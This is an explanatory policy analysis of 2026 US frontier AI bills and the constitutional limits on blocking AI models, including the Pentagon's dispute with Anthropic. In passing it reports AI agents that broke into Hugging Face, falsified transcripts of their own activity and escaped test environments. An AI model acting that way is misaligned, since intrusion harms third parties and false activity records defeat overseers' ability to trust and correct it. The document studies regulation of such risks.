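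The draft specifies how large a harm must be to justify a block, but not how likely. A model with a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people might qualify, although the expected loss is 10 lives, while a model almost certain to kill 40 would not. The draft also covers only a few causes of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that errors in critical infrastructure were among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster. If a faulty model shut down a power grid without evading anyone's controls or attacking anything, Commerce would have no grounds to block it.

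A danger that is a year away is probably not "imminent," so Commerce would have to wait. Once the danger was imminent, Commerce might not have time to win a lawsuit.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

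The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, which took only hours, supports this criticism. If the draft had been law and had displaced the powers officials used that day, they would first have had to persuade a judge that the software flaws Fable 5 could find threatened more than $1 billion in damage, and they would probably have failed. But the shutdown is also a reason to involve a judge, because it cut off every customer and may have prevented very little harm. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from an executive branch that had targeted it.

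A better clause could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for two weeks while a judge decides whether to continue the suspension, and require the judge to weigh the harm of continuing it against the harm of lifting it. Officials could then act quickly, and a mistaken order would soon end.

Critics also object that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not correct this, because the draft gives it no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

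Anthropic at first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

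### FRONTIER and MONITOR

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still in committee. The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish information and report incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July bill, any of these developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.

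Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would license the private organisations that do the audits. The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order after finding in writing that a catastrophic risk is imminent (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary would not need a court's approval first, which is the main difference from Anthropic's draft.

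Trahan's revised version keeps the outside verifiers and the power to block a model. Obernolte has not joined it, although he and Trahan are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, had praised the July bill for setting one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The two descriptions are compatible because that standard sets a goal but does not specify which tests a model must pass.

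Verifiers would have to decide what "adequate" means. They could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke their licences for poor work. But two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company would naturally hire the more lenient one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, also relies on outside verifiers, but it would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current review practice into law, although that review is formally voluntary for developers.

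When officials are slow, FRONTIER puts the public at risk because a company can release its model while an understaffed office works through its files. MONITOR requires prior approval, so the burden falls on the company, which must wait to release its model.

Schiff had explained his reasons in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He called the summer's rogue agents "harbingers" and argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. His argument is a good reason to replace voluntary promises with legal duties, but it does not show that companies should need a licence. A licence requirement for release would also not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

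### SAFE

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They released draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

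The sponsors put much of the burden of proof on developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Jacobs pointed out that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments.

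SAFE is also the only one of the three main bills that deals directly with AI systems that help build their successors. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, could limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, limit the inputs that go into them, or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

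Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule for the same danger. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

Suppose the next model requires 180 days of research at the old speed, and the newest model makes research 20 percent faster. Without a wait, the company finishes in 150 days. If it must wait 75 days to use the newest model, it does 75 days' work at the old speed and the remaining 105 days' work at the new speed, finishing in about 163 days, a delay of less than two weeks. If the newest model doubles the speed of research, the same wait lengthens the project from 90 days to about 128, a delay of more than five weeks. The restriction grows as AI contributes more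 to its own development, and no official has to judge how dangerous that has become. CAISI's limits could be tighter or looser, but CAISI would first have to work out how to measure growth in capability.

The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this its biggest problem.

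### The Sanders and Casar bill

On September 23 Sanders and Casar proposed to ban "superintelligence", which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before developing a model and need final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

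The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified transcripts of their activity, so models with some ability to deceive already exist. On a literal reading, the bill could forbid products that millions of people use, although Casar said it would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors could avoid this by defining each ability with a test and a passing score.

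The pause has no time limit and lasts until the new department issues its rules. The department could prolong it by working slowly if it opposed AI, or end it with a few pages of weak rules if it favoured AI. A sunset clause would prevent an indefinite pause.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

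### The five proposals compared

Some of the lead times in this table are estimates, marked "est.", and they run from the day the President signs the law.

| | Anthropic's draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Releasing or using a model that a court has blocked | Operating without outside assessment, or ignoring a block | Releasing a model without approval | Deploying a model that fails government standards, even internally, or exceeding growth limits | Superintelligence, and all advanced AI development during the pause |
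| To whom | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers | Anyone developing advanced AI |
| Trigger | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | A dangerous model, for a block | Every release | Every deployment, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency halt | Enactment for the pause, and listed abilities for the ban |
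| Who decides | A federal court | Commerce, with licensed private verifiers | Commerce, with private verifiers | Commerce, with its own evaluators | A new Department of AI |
| Who must prove what | Commerce must prove the danger | Developers must satisfy a verifier, and the government must justify a block | Developers must show that a model is fit for release | Developers must meet the standards, and the government must justify an emergency halt | Developers must win approval once the pause ends |
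| Lead time | 6 months (est.) | Blocks at once (est.), verifiers after 18 months (est.) | 24 months (est.) | Halts almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Pause at once (est.), rules after 36 months (est.) |
| End condition | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | The pause ends when rules exist, but the ban has no announced end |

The estimate for FRONTIER reflects how much work its new office would have. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the July bill, lists some of the tasks: licensing the verifiers, writing rules on when they lose their licences, defining a "substantial modification" to a model, reviewing which companies the Act covers, reading confidential reports and collecting fees. Anthropic's draft would start sooner because its evaluators need no licence, which is also why critics expect them to be lax.

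The sponsors of the five bills have not announced an expiration date for any of them. The sponsors of SAFE say it can adapt as the technology changes, but without a required outside review its standards could easily outlast their usefulness.

### Federal override of state law

An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That end date protected the states rather than the companies. Their July bill narrowed the override to three functions and let states continue to regulate how people use AI, but it would still have displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law.

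Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a September Senate draft would have overridden state law while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and creating a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's October draft would have displaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. By December the politics had changed, and FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE all leave stronger state laws in force. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling".

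Supporters of an override argue that companies need one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, reports that Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the July bill, preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". Complying with fifty different laws is a burden, especially for small firms. But the state laws on frontier AI put their main duties on large companies, and New York copied most of its definitions from California, so for now the duplication adds little burden.

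Opponents fear that Congress will replace strong laws with weaker ones. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and even a moral duty to protect their citizens.

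Overriding state AI safety laws is most dangerous when the federal law is rigid. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards, so only Congress could respond if the technology changed. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, says that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

The date an override of state law takes effect also matters. Suppose Congress added an override to SAFE and passed the bill in June 2027. If the override applied at once and the federal duties began 18 months later, developers would have no duty under state or federal law to report incidents until December 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until the federal duties began. It could also leave state laws in force but require states to accept a copy of the federal report, which would remove most of the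 duplicate paperwork.

### An early deadline

To apply the selection rule to the five proposals, suppose first that Congress accepts Lifland and colleagues' forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027. Suppose it also fears that such a system, running inside an American company, will pursue harmful goals. Congress sets the deadline at December 2027, a year away, and passes its chosen bill by June, which would be quick.

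Neither SAFE's standards nor FRONTIER's licensed verifiers would be ready by the deadline, but officials could use the emergency powers in both bills. They would first have to notice the danger, and without evaluators inside the companies they might have only a 40 percent chance of doing so. If they did, they might have a 75 percent chance of stopping the system in time. Under Anthropic's draft, the chance of stopping it in time might fall to 40 percent, because a judge would have to agree.

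MONITOR's approval process would not be ready, and it applies at release, so it would prevent almost none of the harm from a system that a company used only internally. The Sanders and Casar pause does not depend on anyone noticing a danger first, but if 30 percent of the work moved abroad and was just as dangerous there, the pause would not prevent the harm from that work.

| Proposal | What would work by December 2027 | Calculation | Harm prevented |
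|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Court orders | 40% × 40% | 16% |
| FRONTIER | Emergency orders | 40% × 75% | 30% |
| MONITOR | Nothing that covers internal use | | About 0% |
| SAFE | Emergency halts | 40% × 75% | 30% |
| Sanders and Casar | The pause | 100% − 30% | 70% |

If Congress wants to prevent at least half of the harm, its only option is the pause, which is the most restrictive of the five. If preventing 20 percent is enough, Congress could choose FRONTIER, which is as effective as SAFE at this date and will be less restrictive later.

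A less restrictive law could prevent half of the harm. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out research and develop their successors. If Congress also required reports of such work to CAISI, and the reports raised the chance of noticing the danger from 40 to 70 percent, emergency halts would prevent 52.5 percent of the harm (70% × 75%). That would be just enough to make the pause unnecessary.

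A duty to report could start in time. President Biden's reporting rule for frontier models took effect three months after he ordered it, and large developers in California already send summaries of the risks from their internal models to the state. The sponsors of SAFE could therefore still allow 18 months for the standards that officials have yet to write, but require reports within three months. Government evaluators might start within six months, using existing tests at first. These changes would answer much of the complaint that 18 months is too long, and the final law would be no more restrictive.

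### Whether one country can pause alone

The 70 percent figure for the pause depends on what happens abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and anyone who accepts that description will think a unilateral pause is reckless.

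If a share *m* of the paused work moves to other countries, where it is *d* times as dangerous as it would have been in the United States, the pause prevents a fraction 1 − *m* × *d* of the harm. With *m* at 30 percent, the pause prevents 70 percent of the harm if foreign developers are as careful as American ones, and 40 percent if their work is twice as dangerous. If their work is more than about 3.3 times as dangerous, the pause increases the harm.

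The 30 percent figure is probably too high over six months, because researchers can move quickly but large data centres cannot, and American export controls limit which countries can buy the best chips. Over ten years, it may be too low. This favours a short pause over a long one, even for people who think a long one would be safer if every country joined.

Foreign developers can also continue their own work. If American companies are nine months ahead, a pause by them alone delays the danger by about nine months at most, and foreign companies may then build the dangerous systems first. The delay is valuable if scientists use it to find a way to control them or diplomats use it to reach an agreement. Otherwise, the United States loses its lead and gains little safety.

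Casar replied that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for domestic law, but it does not address development abroad. The bill would address that by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

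In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Their position falls between a race and a unilateral pause. A statute could reflect it by letting a pause lapse after nine months unless the other main AI-producing countries had joined. Americans would then know the longest they might have to pause alone, and negotiators would have a deadline.

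### A late deadline

Suppose instead that Congress trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which places most of the risk of a major AI disaster after 2031. Congress sets the deadline at December 2030, four years away, and again passes a bill by June 2027. Any of the five laws would be working by that deadline, so Congress can compare all five on how well they work and how much they restrict.

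The next estimates multiply the chance that an assessment finds a dangerous fault by the chance that the law then makes the company fix it.

| Proposal | Fault found | Fix required | Harm prevented | Reason for the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | 50% | 50% | 25% | Evaluators compete to be lenient, and many faults fall below the threshold |
| FRONTIER | 70% | 75% | 53% | Verifiers can lose their licences, but there are no binding standards |
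| MONITOR | 70% | 95% | 67% | The same kind of verifiers, but no release without approval |
| SAFE | 85% | 95% | 81% | Government evaluators work inside the company and apply binding standards |
| Sanders and Casar | 90% | 95% | 86% | Officials also see the plans before development begins |

The proposals are listed roughly from least to most restrictive, so Congress should choose the first one that meets its target. The table below shows that choice for four targets at both deadlines.

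| Harm that Congress wants to prevent | Deadline December 2027 | Deadline December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% | FRONTIER | Anthropic's draft |
| At least 50% | Sanders and Casar | FRONTIER |
| At least 65% | Sanders and Casar | MONITOR |
| At least 80% | None of the five | SAFE |

Redrafting the bills would not settle two kinds of disagreement in Congress. Two members could agree on every estimate and still disagree because one would accept half the risk and the other only a fifth of it. Members who would accept the same level of risk could also choose different bills because they believe different forecasters.

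The result for SAFE is especially sensitive to the share of dangerous faults that government evaluators find. If they found 84 percent instead of 85, SAFE would fall just below the 80 percent target. If the government could not hire good evaluators and they found only 65 percent, SAFE would prevent about 62 percent of the harm, less than MONITOR. Private verifiers can pay higher salaries, but the companies they assess may be their customers. Choosing between government evaluators and private verifiers depends largely on a guess about how well the government will recruit.

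MONITOR and SAFE are also hard to rank by restrictiveness. MONITOR requires a company to ask permission, but only at release. SAFE covers laboratory work, so it could slow research. A company that mostly wants to launch products quickly might prefer SAFE's inspectors if they worked fast, while a research team would probably prefer MONITOR.

If Congress passed FRONTIER first, it would find it difficult to wait for the verifiers' assessments before deciding on a licence. MONITOR would need about 30 months from the start of debate, so Congress would have to take it up by June 2028 to meet the 2030 deadline, but FRONTIER's verifiers would not start until about December 2028. Incident reports would be more useful evidence for the decision because they need no licensed verifiers and could begin in 2027.

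### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some critics of SAFE say it would end such releases. The law could have that effect without forbidding open weights.

A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can obey a halt order by turning the model off, but a company that has published the weights cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. Users can also remove safeguards by training their copies further, so an open-weight model could not meet a standard that required the safeguards to last. Liability is also harder to manage for a developer that gives its model away, because it cannot include the expected cost of lawsuits in its prices as a company that sells access can.

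Much of SAFE's effect would therefore depend on the standards the government wrote under it. A 2025 bill was more explicit. It counted open-source release as deployment, which it prohibited unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day. A developer that complied with that bill could still publish its weights, whereas no developer could do so if SAFE's standards required every model to be recallable.

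Supporters of open weights value them because outside scientists can study the models, small firms can build on them without paying a rival, and no company or government can switch them off. The last of these is also the main safety objection, because a dangerous model published by mistake can't be withdrawn. The reasoning about the value of waiting applies well here, since delaying publication for a year would only keep users from one version for that year.

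Instead of banning developers from publishing a model's weights, Congress could, for example, require them to sell access for twelve months first and then let them publish if no serious danger had appeared. That would not suit a developer without the computers to serve customers, so the government could let such a developer give approved researchers access instead.

The rule should also compare a model with those that people can already download. Stopping an American developer from publishing a model prevents almost no harm, and is hard to justify, if an equally capable one is freely available from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. But a delay could prevent a great deal of harm if the American model is far more capable than anything available. A fixed computing threshold would treat these two cases alike, while CAISI could tell them apart by running the same tests on the American model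 and the available ones.

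## Whether courts would let a government block an AI model

A few AI bills before Congress, including the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would let officials block a model. A company that received such an order could challenge it in court. It might argue that the order restricts speech protected by the First Amendment, that the officials had no power to issue it, or that they gave the company no fair chance to respond.

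In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine possible legal challenges to two controls they consider sound policy: a licence that developers would need before training or releasing a model, and a system for keeping dangerous AI research secret. They expect courts to accept a carefully written licensing law but to be much more suspicious of the secrecy system.

### Whether code and weights are speech

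In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that his program expressed ideas just as the paper did.

A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely agreed in 1999. The panel protected source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its export rules before the rehearing. No court therefore has to follow *Bernstein*, though it is influential.

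Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code. They are billions or trillions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine, and nobody reads them one by one or uses them to explain an idea. But engineers write training algorithms in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with each other, so courts would probably protect those algorithms, and would certainly protect an academic paper about them.

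The opposing argument is that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its function cannot be separated from its expression. A city can regulate a skyscraper's lift shafts without affecting its façade, but a rule about a model's weights changes the text it produces. People also use models to write things they want to say, and other people want to read the results. The Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it.

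Mark and Scher accept much of this for a model's output, which they expect courts to treat as the user's speech. But an audience alone would not make the model a speaker, just as hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. Their view of weights is less convincing for open-weight models. A university team that publishes weights so other scientists can examine them is doing something close to what Bernstein did, even if nobody can read the numbers directly.

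Whether an AI model counts as speech may matter less than either side suggests, because courts have repeatedly let governments regulate what software does while accepting that it might also be speech. They have upheld limits on software that unlocks copy-protected films, simulates nuclear reactors or helps people make untraceable guns.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in January 2025, when it upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech. They applied a fairly lenient test because Congress could justify the law by the danger of China collecting Americans' data, which did not depend on what the videos said. They let Congress act on a reasonable prediction that China might use the app this way, without proof that it had done so. The ruling helps a legislature that wants to act before harm has occurred, but the case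 concerned a foreign adversary, and a law blocking an American company's AI model would be harder to defend.

### Stopping speech in advance

A prior restraint bans speech before it occurs, rather than punishing it afterwards. The English Crown's licensing of printing presses was an early example. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, because readers can't judge whether a ban was justified if they never see the banned article.

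In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". An order forbidding a scientist to publish AI research would probably have to meet that standard. Mark and Scher doubt that it could, because nobody has demonstrated AI's destructive power as the United States demonstrated the atomic bomb's. The hacking incidents of 2026 are better evidence of danger, but they still fall far short of that.

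Courts are more tolerant of a licence, under which officials examine each case and may say yes. If the licence affects speech, the law must normally contain four safeguards:

- a clear standard for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system in 1965, largely because a cinema owner whose film the censors rejected had to sue to challenge the decision and had no assurance of a quick ruling.

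The government's reason for refusing to license an AI model also matters. A rule that depends on what somebody says is "content-based" and must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that less restrictive means would not work. A rule that does not depend on the message need only serve an important interest and fit that interest reasonably well, even if a less restrictive option exists.

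| Measure | How a court would probably see it | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a scientist to publish a paper on training methods | A prior restraint | Nearly certain, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Refusing a release licence because the model writes instructions for making a pathogen | A content-based licence | A compelling interest and no lighter means that would work |
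| Refusing a release licence because the model can break into computers by itself | A limit on what software does | An important interest and a reasonable fit |
| Ordering a company to stop running a model on its own machines | Mainly a limit on conduct | A power in a statute, and fair procedure |

A test for dangerous biological knowledge has to look at the text a model produces, so there is a real chance that courts would apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of settling disputes, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher consider help with biological weapons a close parallel, but warn that some judges may find the loss of control over an AI system too abstract.

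A legislature that always chose the least restrictive law would often do more than the Constitution requires. Its laws would also be more likely to survive if a court did apply strict scrutiny, because the legislature would already have compared the alternatives.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which a court stopped a publication. Howard Morland, a writer, interviewed scientists and officials and used public information to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it".

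The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats restricted data as secret from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government accepted that the information was publicly available, but argued that the danger came from explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, with some reluctance. He reasoned that freedom of speech could not extend to information so destructive that it might endanger life and end everyone's freedom to speak.

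In September a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter that contained much of the same information. The government had nothing left to protect, so it dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. *The Progressive* printed the article that November, after the injunction had delayed it for several months.

Warren's decision is therefore a weak precedent. It binds no other court, no higher court approved it, and it concerned a weapon whose effects everyone knew. The collapse of the case also shows that an injunction works poorly once several people have the information. This problem would be worse for model weights, because a person with a copy needs only computers to use it, whereas a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and a factory to build a bomb.

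Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. If a developer published weights from which anyone could extract the design of a nuclear weapon, the weights might be restricted data under the Act. If the developer kept the weights private and filtered the model's answers, perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be restricted data. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" violate the Act, so the government may not need a new law to block the release of such a model.

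No court has tested this theory, and it covers only nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether secrecy is still the right tool. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. If AI models let anyone do the same, guarding plutonium may be more useful than trying to keep the information secret.

### A clear grant of power from Congress

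An agency can block a model only if Congress has given it that power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal towards other sources of energy. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

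Mark and Scher have no doubt that regulating frontier AI is a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. They conclude that no existing agency could require a licence for frontier models. President Biden based his reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, but that law was meant to secure supplies for national defence and would be a risky basis for keeping a product off the market. A later case supports their caution. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let the President impose tariffs, even though the Act lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency.

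A statute that told an agency to "promote safe AI" would invite a lawsuit. It would be much safer for Congress to state explicitly that the agency may forbid a model's release, and what danger justifies doing so. Such a standard also protects companies, because an official who may act only against a specified danger can't easily use the power to settle a political quarrel.

The agency would then have to write detailed rules, and Mark and Scher list how long each step can take:

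| Step | Longest usual time |
|---|---|
| White House review of the proposed rule | 90 days |
| Public comment | 60 days, or 180 for complex rules |
| White House review of the final rule | 90 days |
| Approval of forms that collect information from ten or more people or companies | 268 days |

With a 60-day comment period, the first three steps take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. If the agency designed its forms only after finishing the rule, the total would be 508 days, or almost 17 months. The agency would need new approval for the forms whenever it changed what it asked developers to report.

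Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 audit found that they issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts interpret the exception narrowly. One judge blocked the federal Covid-19 mask mandate on public transport, partly because the judge ruled that the health agency had misused the exception.

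A complete exemption would also end the public's chance to point out mistakes. To keep some of that protection, Congress could let the agency issue a rule immediately but require it to collect comments afterwards. The rule would expire after a year unless the agency had answered them. The industry would lose the protection of the delay, though the comments could still protect it.

### Notice, a hearing and prompt review

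The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

Mark and Scher expect due process to cause little trouble for licensing, as long as the statute makes clear when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. Due process would matter more for a halt order, which takes away something a company already has. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that the government must normally tell a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before applying such a label. The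 government can skip these steps only if it shows a particular need for urgency.

A hearing makes halt orders less restrictive on average because it corrects some mistakes. Its timing determines whether it also delays the order. Suppose a fifth of proposed halt orders rest on a factual mistake, a hearing takes two weeks and catches three quarters of those mistakes, and a court corrects the rest after 200 days.

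| Procedure | Delay before a justified order starts | Average days of wrongful shutdown per order proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate order, with only a court to correct it | None | 40 (20% × 200) |
| Immediate order, with a hearing during the next two weeks | None | 12.1 (15% × 14 + 5% × 200) |
| Hearing first, then the order | 14 days | 10 (5% × 200) |

Most of the benefit comes from having a hearing at all. Holding it before the order spares companies only about two more days of wrongful shutdown on average than holding it afterwards, and it leaves a truly dangerous model running for two weeks. Officials should act first and hold the hearing immediately afterwards if the danger could arrive within those two weeks, but they lose nothing by holding the hearing first if the danger is months away. The constitutional rule makes roughly the same distinction.

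### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used emergency powers against the AI company Anthropic, and two courts that reviewed the episode disagreed. American military and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

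On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal decision followed on March 3, under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers.

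Anthropic sued twice because each statute has its own process for court challenges. On August 27 a federal trial court in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no chance to reply, and misused a statute about sabotage by an "adversary".

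The statute at issue in California contains a version of the least restrictive instrument test. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and must tell Congress which measures he considered. Hegseth repeated that phrase in his documents but did not discuss any such measures. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude.

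A hearing would probably have exposed another mistake, this one in the only risk analysis. The official who was negotiating with Anthropic wrote that analysis, a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The official warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

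The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to look for less intrusive measures and could simply have stopped buying the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility and that he had acted within the Act and the Constitution, according to the entry in Clearinghouse's lawsuit database, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

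The rulings concern different statutes, so neither overturned the other, and the exclusion under the 2018 Act remained in force. Both courts considered the same conduct and similar constitutional objections, but they differed mainly in how far they trusted the government's judgement about national security. The California court found the government's stated reasons implausible after comparing them with the evidence, while the D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Secretary.

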